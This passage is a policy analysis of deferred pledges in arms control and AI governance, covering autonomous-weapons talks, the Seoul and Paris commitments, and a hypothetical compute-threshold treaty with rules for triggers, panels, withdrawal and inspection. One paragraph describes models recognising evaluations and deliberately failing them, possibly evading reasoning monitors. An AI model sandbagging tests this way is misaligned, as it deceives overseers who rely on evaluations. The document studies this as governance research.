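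Even more states, 163, voted that autumn for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee. Such votes are weak evidence of support for a treaty because the resolutions ask for little. In the 2025 draft, the General Assembly called on the convention's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". After 156 states backed it, Stop Killer Robots complained that it did not launch negotiations. A government could vote for such a resolution and still prefer a political declaration to a treaty.

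Of the 76 states Human Rights Watch counted, 70 were parties to the convention. Under Article 8, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) reads it, any party can propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. If all 70 had written to the Secretary-General in support, they could have had a conference without anyone's consent at the review conference.

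This route has drawbacks. States that favour negotiations in speeches may not sign a letter that overrides the United States. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which objectors would take to mean by consensus. Supporters could then have a negotiating mandate and still fail to get a protocol adopted. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, like the one Canada arranged for landmines.

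### Was the November mandate progress?

Thöni called the mandate a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks and said it showed that diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry described it as "a significant step forward", according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The 2023 mandate allowed the experts to produce only elements of an instrument, but now they are to write the instrument itself. Governments that oppose a treaty accepted both the drafting and the date. The consensus rule ruled out a treaty mandate that week, so the realistic alternative was probably a weaker text or none. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

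In June, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) described the conference as a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol. After the conference, ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. It is concerned partly about delay. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that delay puts civilians at risk. Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer told ABC News that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

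The Red Cross has the stronger case on whether the pledge will become binding. The parties spent three years working on parts of an instrument without settling its legal status, and they will now spend two more on an instrument whose status is still unsettled. The parties most likely to refuse a binding text can still veto it. If the experts miss the 2028 date, the parties can renew the mandate, as they have done before, without any government losing anything it values.

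Thöni can fairly reply that it sometimes makes sense to decide the form last, because governments may accept a binding text more easily once they have seen its contents. Unlike drafting under the Shannon mandate on fissile material, drafting on autonomous weapons will very likely begin, since the group has worked on the subject for years. But it could still end in a political text, as the small arms talks did.

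Delay also makes a binding agreement harder to reach, a problem Thöni's argument leaves out. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded while armies had only prototypes. By 2028 more armies will probably have trained with autonomous weapons and made plans that depend on them.

### What China says it is waiting for

Of the major powers, China has the position closest to a textbook deferred pledge. In April 2018 it told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose banning their development. It has since said it supports a legally binding instrument when conditions are ripe.

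China has not published criteria for deciding when conditions are ripe. It has stressed that states must first agree on definitions. Outsiders can track progress toward that agreement, but under the consensus rule China can block it. China's position includes no date and no promise to refrain from building the weapons in the meantime.

China's definition matters as much as its condition. In a 2018 working paper it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

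- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out their task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and injure regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They can learn from their surroundings and develop in ways people did not expect.

The paper presents these as basic features of a single kind of weapon, so a weapon seems to need all five to meet the definition. A drone that hunts for tanks on its own would fall outside it if the drone had an off switch or attacked only vehicles of a certain shape. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, because it would be as dangerous to their own soldiers as to the enemy. Its indiscriminate effects would also make it unlawful already.

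In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the features above, and acceptable ones, which people control and can suspend at any time. Most treaty supporters favour a similar approach, with some weapons banned and others regulated, but they would draw the line differently. The Red Cross would ban weapons that target people even if a soldier could switch them off.

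A treaty using the Chinese definition would be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because states would give up almost nothing they planned to do. It might still have some value, since it would bind China to a rule on autonomous weapons for the first time and the parties could tighten the rule later. But counting the governments that "support a binding instrument" gives China's offer the same weight as Austria's, though the two would ban very different weapons.

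### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, also held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this statement. Neither side had to give up anything, since neither had announced plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The statement includes no way to verify compliance, and inspecting a rival's nuclear command system would reveal what each side most wants to hide.

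The steps of September and November 2026 concerned a dialogue on AI, a channel for incidents, and human control of military decisions. Human control of military decisions is a much wider subject than that of the 2024 sentence, because these decisions include choosing targets, and armies already use software for that.

The two governments are also most likely to mean different things by the same words here. American policy has asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats have long resisted the phrase "meaningful human control", which the Red Cross and many treaty supporters use. A commander who approves an attack area and lets a drone pick targets inside it has exercised judgment in the American sense. Whether that is human control in the Chinese sense depends on whether someone can still call the drone back.

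A channel for reporting incidents needs less agreement than a treaty. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the same summer as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the hotline did not require either side to accept inspectors or limits. A channel for AI would be useful mainly if a system did something its owners had not ordered and the other side might mistake it for an attack. It would work only if the government responsible for the system admitted the fault quickly.

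A dialogue, a channel and a shared principle are closer to politically binding statements than to deferred pledges, because none of them promises a binding rule. None has reached the first step of conversion. They could still matter to the drafting in Geneva, because a definition of human control that both the United States and China accepted would remove one of the harder disputes. But the two governments might equally use their private talks as a reason to avoid the multilateral ones.

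### The Paris Call and the Secretary-General's framework

On 9 November 2026, a week before the review conference, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have AI systems tested by outsiders "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

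Each signatory judges for itself whether the condition "where appropriate" is met. A company that skips an outside test can say that the test was not appropriate, and nobody can show that it broke its word. The promise of alerts is firmer, since others may learn of an incident and ask why they were not told. Neither promise provides for a later binding rule, so the Paris Call is not on course to become binding unless its signatories decide to build on it.

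Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres went further and called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This is an appeal, and it would become a pledge only if at least one government accepted it. The framework could also be binding or voluntary. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so somebody else will have to press governments when the year is up. The fate of his deadline for autonomous weapons suggests that a date set from outside does little by itself, even when the Red Cross and the pope call for the same thing.

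### The Seoul commitments on risk thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies that develop advanced AI, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. A few others joined later. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They were to publish their policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

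The signatories are companies, so their promise can't become a treaty obligation unless governments take it up. It does have an interim restraint, a date and the beginnings of a trigger, which most of the government pledges lack. A company might say, for example, that it will not release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and outsiders could in principle test for that. But each company sets its own threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the threshold has been crossed, much as the Pentagon decided whether a substitute for landmines was suitable.

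Governments also made a deferred pledge at the same summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks and aimed to have proposals ready to discuss by the Paris summit. The Paris summit adopted no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its general declaration.

The companies did somewhat better at publishing their policies. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, though some signatories had none. The policies have since become more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause training unilaterally when its safeguards were not ready, and argued that stopping alone would do little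 good if others carried on. If every company reasons this way, none will pause. Governments make the same argument when they wait for a rival to join a treaty.

Part of the Seoul promise has become binding through domestic law. The European Union now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law does not set the thresholds, and a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

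## Writing an AI pledge that can become binding

An if-then commitment is a deferred pledge with a trigger. It is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event happens. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers wrote in *Science* to recommend commitments that would take effect when a system shows a dangerous ability named in advance. The Seoul company commitments have this form, though each company judges whether it has passed the threshold it set. Governments have not put an if-then commitment into a treaty on advanced AI, but researchers have proposed how they might.

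### Proposals for a treaty

Most proposals set their limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models that take more operations tend to be more capable, and inspectors can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that earlier treaty proposals put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Domestic rules have been looser. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations.

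Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a threshold, developers would face audits of their models, security against theft and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. An earlier outline of the treaty would have let a developer continue if it showed that the yearly risk of losing control was below 0.002%, but nobody can measure such a risk for AI. The treaty gives the decision to the network instead of the developer, but a government would have to let foreign officials stop its own companies.

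The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods, and would impose limits at once. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research on better algorithms. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

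An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about half its rated speed. Sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but two weeks to reach 10²². The chip rule protects the ban well, but it would do little to enforce the lower threshold.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for not waiting for a trigger. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a trigger may be set too high. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive checks. A model that can do AI research might also find algorithms that need fewer chips, which would weaken any limit on chips. During the wait, chips would spread and governments might build secret data centres.

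These reasons are good, but the paper acknowledges that governments are not yet willing to sign. It suggests starting with transparency measures and adding limits as support grows. That is close to a deferred pledge, with political will as its condition.

Limits also need a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit rules of earlier treaties and found that none defined when the treaty's purpose had been met. Finke then rated possible conditions for relaxing AI limits. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

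Finke recommends a five-year agreement whose limits bind immediately. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This reverses the usual deferred pledge, in which the limits bind only once future conditions are met.

### Choosing the trigger

Suppose that Arvania has the world's leading AI companies and that Belmark, an imaginary rival, is seven months behind, about the gap that Finke assumes between the United States and China. Belmark buys its best chips from Arvania. Their diplomats have drafted this clause:

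> Once a developer in either country has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, both countries will halt training above that level until they agree that adequate safeguards exist.

A company could build a leading model without reaching the number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The strongest may have used more. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure also covers the later stages of training and that the disclosure is bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power.

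A fixed threshold also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ today if that trend continues.

| Years after signing | Operations needed | H100 chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 23,000 |
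| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 7,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 95 |

Some proposals would have the parties review the threshold every year, but if changing it requires consensus, one government can keep an outdated threshold in place. Arvania and Belmark could instead have the threshold fall by two thirds each year unless both agree otherwise. By the fifth year, however, it would be low enough to cover many universities and small companies, so the yearly cuts could not continue indefinitely.

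Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to adopt common limits and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This is an if-then commitment, and it would be harder to get around with better algorithms than a limit on the number of operations.

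Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that models with downloadable weights improved about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models improved overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

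Belmark might prefer to test what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposed controlled trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model and 100 without it, and the trigger is a doubling of the success rate. If the model's true effect is to raise the rate from 10% to 20%, the measured increase will fall short of the trigger by chance in roughly half of all trials. The governments would therefore have to set the trigger well below the increase they fear.

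Leading models also often suspect they are being tested. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task 60% of the time, and the trigger is 50%. If it recognises the test in half of its attempts and fails those on purpose, it will score 30%. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model was trying. Testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, or train it to do its best, but a capable enough model might evade both methods.

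The pledge could also require developers to show that a model is safe before continuing. But the UK's AI safety institute has said that tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban. A workable compromise for Arvania and Belmark is to use the count of operations to decide which models they test and let the test result trigger the halt. A developer's refusal to allow the test would also trigger the halt.

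### Choosing the judge

The draft clause does not say who decides whether a model has met the trigger. Arvania has more to lose from a halt, so it has a reason to deny a positive result, and Belmark has a reason to claim one. Suppose that when a model has met the trigger, Arvania says so 40% of the time and Belmark 95%. When no model has met it, Arvania wrongly says one has 5% of the time and Belmark 40%.

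The governments could start the halt only if both consent, or let it start unless both object. They could also let a panel of five decide. In the table, each government appoints two members, who vote as that government wishes, and the neutral fifth member is right 80% of the time.

| Who decides | Halt starts when it should | Halt starts when it should not | If Arvania wants to avoid the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
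| Both governments must agree | 38% | 2% | It withholds consent |
| A majority of the panel | 85% | 10% | It must win over the neutral member |
| The halt starts unless both object | 97% | 43% | It must persuade Belmark or leave the treaty |

The percentages are invented, and they matter less than the pattern. Mutual consent almost never stops training by mistake, but it lets the leader block the halt. The default rule lets almost every halt go ahead, but it would also let Belmark stop Arvania's companies on a pretext. On balance, the panel does much better than either, provided both governments accept the neutral member.

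The same rules have different effects once the halt has begun. If ending it also requires both governments' consent, Arvania cannot end it alone, because a consent rule favors whatever is already in place. If a panel majority can end the halt, Arvania needs three votes. If the halt continues unless both governments object, Belmark alone can keep it going. A government that fears being trapped will look closely at how the halt ends before it accepts rules that make it easy to start.

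A reluctant government can also disable the body that decides disputes. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization has adopted its panels' rulings unless every member, including the winner, objects. The United States later blocked appointments to the appeals body until it could no longer hear cases, which let losing governments stall rulings by appealing. Arvania and Belmark should therefore let their panel decide even if one side's members stay away.

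### Deadline, interim restraint and entry into force

In the older cases, a deadline worked best when governments would lose something they wanted by missing it. Belmark wants chips, so Arvania could offer it 100,000 H100s in four batches, each delivered after a completed step, such as agreeing on the test or admitting the first inspectors. One batch of 25,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months, so Arvania would insist on monitoring the chips it sold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar bargain, in which the United States could replace some broad export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips.

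Arvania would also need a reason to hurry. A joint halt on training above 10²⁶ operations could start at signature and expire after twelve months. Arvania's companies would lose time during the halt, while Belmark's would know that Arvania's could speed ahead if the talks failed. An open-ended halt would probably weaken the pressure for a treaty, as the fissile material halts did.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose another kind of interim restraint. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and no company could use more than 15% of its computing power to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year would probably not be enough, and want governments to use that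 time to set up something more durable.

The treaty should take effect once Arvania and Belmark have both ratified it, and other countries could join later without delaying it. The two governments could bar new conditions at ratification, like the one that held up START II. They could also apply the inspection rules provisionally from the day they sign, so that inspectors would not have to wait for entry into force, as the test ban's inspectors have.

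### Leaving the agreement

The withdrawal clause determines how much warning the other side gets. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest-built leading AI data centre took about that long to construct. The START treaty required six months, and the nuclear ban treaty requires twelve.

Suppose Belmark gives four months' notice and keeps the 100,000 chips. Once the notice runs out, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, so Arvania would have less than five months' warning. With only 25,000 chips, the run would take three months, and Arvania would have seven months' warning. The two could gain more time by agreeing to keep monitoring equipment in place for a year after a withdrawal, though Belmark could still remove it by force.

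Under Finke's plan, a government that wants out can also end the agreement after five years by refusing every proposed condition and any extension. Automatic renewal would prevent this, but it would make governments bargain harder at the start, as Fearon's work on long agreements predicts. One automatic two-year extension would be a reasonable compromise.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally lets a party leave only if every party agrees, or if the parties meant to allow withdrawal. But a government that felt trapped could still break the treaty. Finke would omit the clause only if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop advanced AI.

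With these choices the clause becomes longer:

1. Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must undergo a joint test. The figure falls by two thirds each year.
2. If the model at least doubles novices' success on the agreed task, or its developer refuses the test, both countries halt training above the current figure.
3. A panel of five decides by majority within 30 days, even if some members stay away. The same panel decides when the halt ends.
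4. Both countries observe a halt for twelve months from signature, and inspections begin at once.
5. The agreement takes effect when both have ratified it without new conditions.
6. It lasts five years, with one automatic extension of two years. Either party may leave on four months' notice, and monitoring continues for a year.

Belmark would probably accept most of this in return for the chips. Arvania might not, because governments have seldom let outsiders decide whether to restrict a technology in which they lead. Arvania could accept the first, fourth and fifth articles now and leave the panel for later, but the clause would then be only a promise to test models.

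### How inspectors could check

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) divide verification into finding the chips, learning what they are used for, and confirming that a tested model is the one in use. Inspectors could start on the first task immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings, because few companies make the chips and smaller sites can train a model together.

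The second task is harder. One approach is for a data centre to record all its work and show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s has nine million chip-days in a 90-day quarter, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2.3 million, so inspectors who can account for three quarters of the chip-days can rule out such a run at that site. They would have to account for 97% once the 10²⁶ figure had fallen for two years, and for 99.9% after five. If a cheat could spread the run over ten such sites, inspectors would have to account for 97% from the start.

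Inspectors could check the records by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both governments trust, but someone would have to build it first. Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips might be simpler. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send text. A group of 128 chips with a slow link to the outside could therefore serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit the links this way with small changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors could watch the equipment.

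Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check compliance:

| Method | How close to ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Ready with little preparation | Depends on how many people know of the cheating and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Ready with little preparation | People may lie successfully |
| Spying | In use already | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |
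| Devices that read data passing between chips | Needs research, though engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Needs research | Requires trusted computers to analyse the readings |
| Security features inside chips | Needs research | Governments may have to replace insecure chips |

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one device for existing chips in less than two years, but most of the methods they studied need years of research. According to Baker and colleagues, a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until research advances. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on visits, interviews and intelligence.

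Checking would also expose secrets. The most valuable are a company's models, data and code, and an inspector who copied them could give a rival the product. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspection could slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They recommend devices that analyse data confidentially, and want experts to vet each device thoroughly, because a rival might spy through a sensor it supplied.

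Companies already face a version of this problem with outside evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Under the clause, Belmark would similarly have to accept the panel's findings about an Arvanian company without seeing much of the evidence. It would probably demand that its own two members see everything, and Arvania's companies would strongly object.

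According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI performs. If that worked well, two governments might copy the arrangement, but Anthropic invited these evaluators, and an inspector from a rival state would be harder to accept.

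### How far the arms control analogy holds

Negotiating the chemical weapons ban and the test ban took decades, and an AI agreement may not have that long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned in June 2026 that AI able to design and improve its own successors without human help might arrive within two years. Even the faster mine ban took 29 months from Canada's invitation to entry into force. If the computing operations needed to reach a given ability fell threefold each year, they would fall about fourteenfold in that time.

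Governments have sometimes moved faster. The 1963 test ban took only a few weeks once negotiators left out underground tests, though they had years of earlier talks to draw on. An AI agreement that covered only large, visible data centres at first might be similarly quick, but it would leave out smaller or hidden ones.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, stress that governments built nuclear weapons while private companies lead in AI. This makes it harder for a government to promise restraint, but not impossible, since the chemical weapons treaty covers private factories too. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.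 A leading company gains if the law stops its competitors from catching up, so governments have reason to examine such requests carefully.

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, such as the sensor readings that identified banned missiles under the 1987 treaty. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no similar instrument can show whether an AI system will cause harm. But inspectors can still check a limit on training, because they can measure the chips and electricity that training uses.

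A more serious difference is that a state has to build each warhead, but anyone who obtains a model's files can make as many copies as they like, so inspectors could never confirm that a country had destroyed the last copy. Germs pose the same problem, but unlike germs, a leading model still takes thousands of expensive chips to train, so inspectors have a better chance of catching the training than of finding the copies.

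The best argument for the analogy with arms control is that few developers lead the field in AI and they use enormous buildings. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Satellites and electricity records can reveal sites like these, much as they reveal uranium enrichment plants.

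But breaking the clause would take only a tiny part of the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 23,000 chips, about 0.14% of the total. Anthropic also warned in June that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country that cheats while others pause could take the lead.

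The analogy is therefore strongest for the largest training runs over the next few years, and it weakens as smaller runs become dangerous. Nuclear inspectors never had to lower their limits each year, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink threefold annually as the compute needed for a given AI capability does.

### Rules that come too early or too late

Critics argue that early rules lock in decisions about things people do not yet understand. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is a fair example. Biden's order used it in 2023, and so did a California bill in 2024, but by 2026 most of the Claude models Anthropic released fell below it. A treaty that had adopted the figure without a way to update it would now do little and be hard to amend.

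Supporters can reply that a treaty can include its own corrections, such as the falling figure in the clause. Finke's plan answers the objection more fully, because the parties would apply a simple limit first, then use the following years to learn when they could safely relax it. By contrast, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed states to research before any binding limits. That was reasonable for a slow problem, but Finke argues that AI is moving too fast for this approach.

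An early limit that turns out to be unnecessary would still do some harm. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, and a country that was behind might refuse to lift a limit that held back its rival. A fixed end date reduces this risk, though it also gives companies a date to prepare for.

The opposite objection is that a trigger that depends on a dangerous model takes effect only after the model exists. Under the clause, testing might take two months and the panel another 30 days. By then, the developer could already be using the model inside the company, or a thief could have copied it. Arvania and Belmark could reduce the delay by testing a model several times during training and requiring the developer to pause training until each result is known. Perplexity is a poor trigger on its own, but it could still be a useful early warning, because developers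 can use it to forecast how strong a model will be before the later stages of training.

They could also set the trigger well below the level they consider dangerous. If they fear what a run of 10²⁷ operations would produce today, a limit of 10²⁶ leaves a tenfold margin. If the limit stayed fixed and algorithms improved threefold a year, that margin would last about two years. The falling limit would preserve the margin for longer, but only while inspectors could track ever smaller groups of chips.
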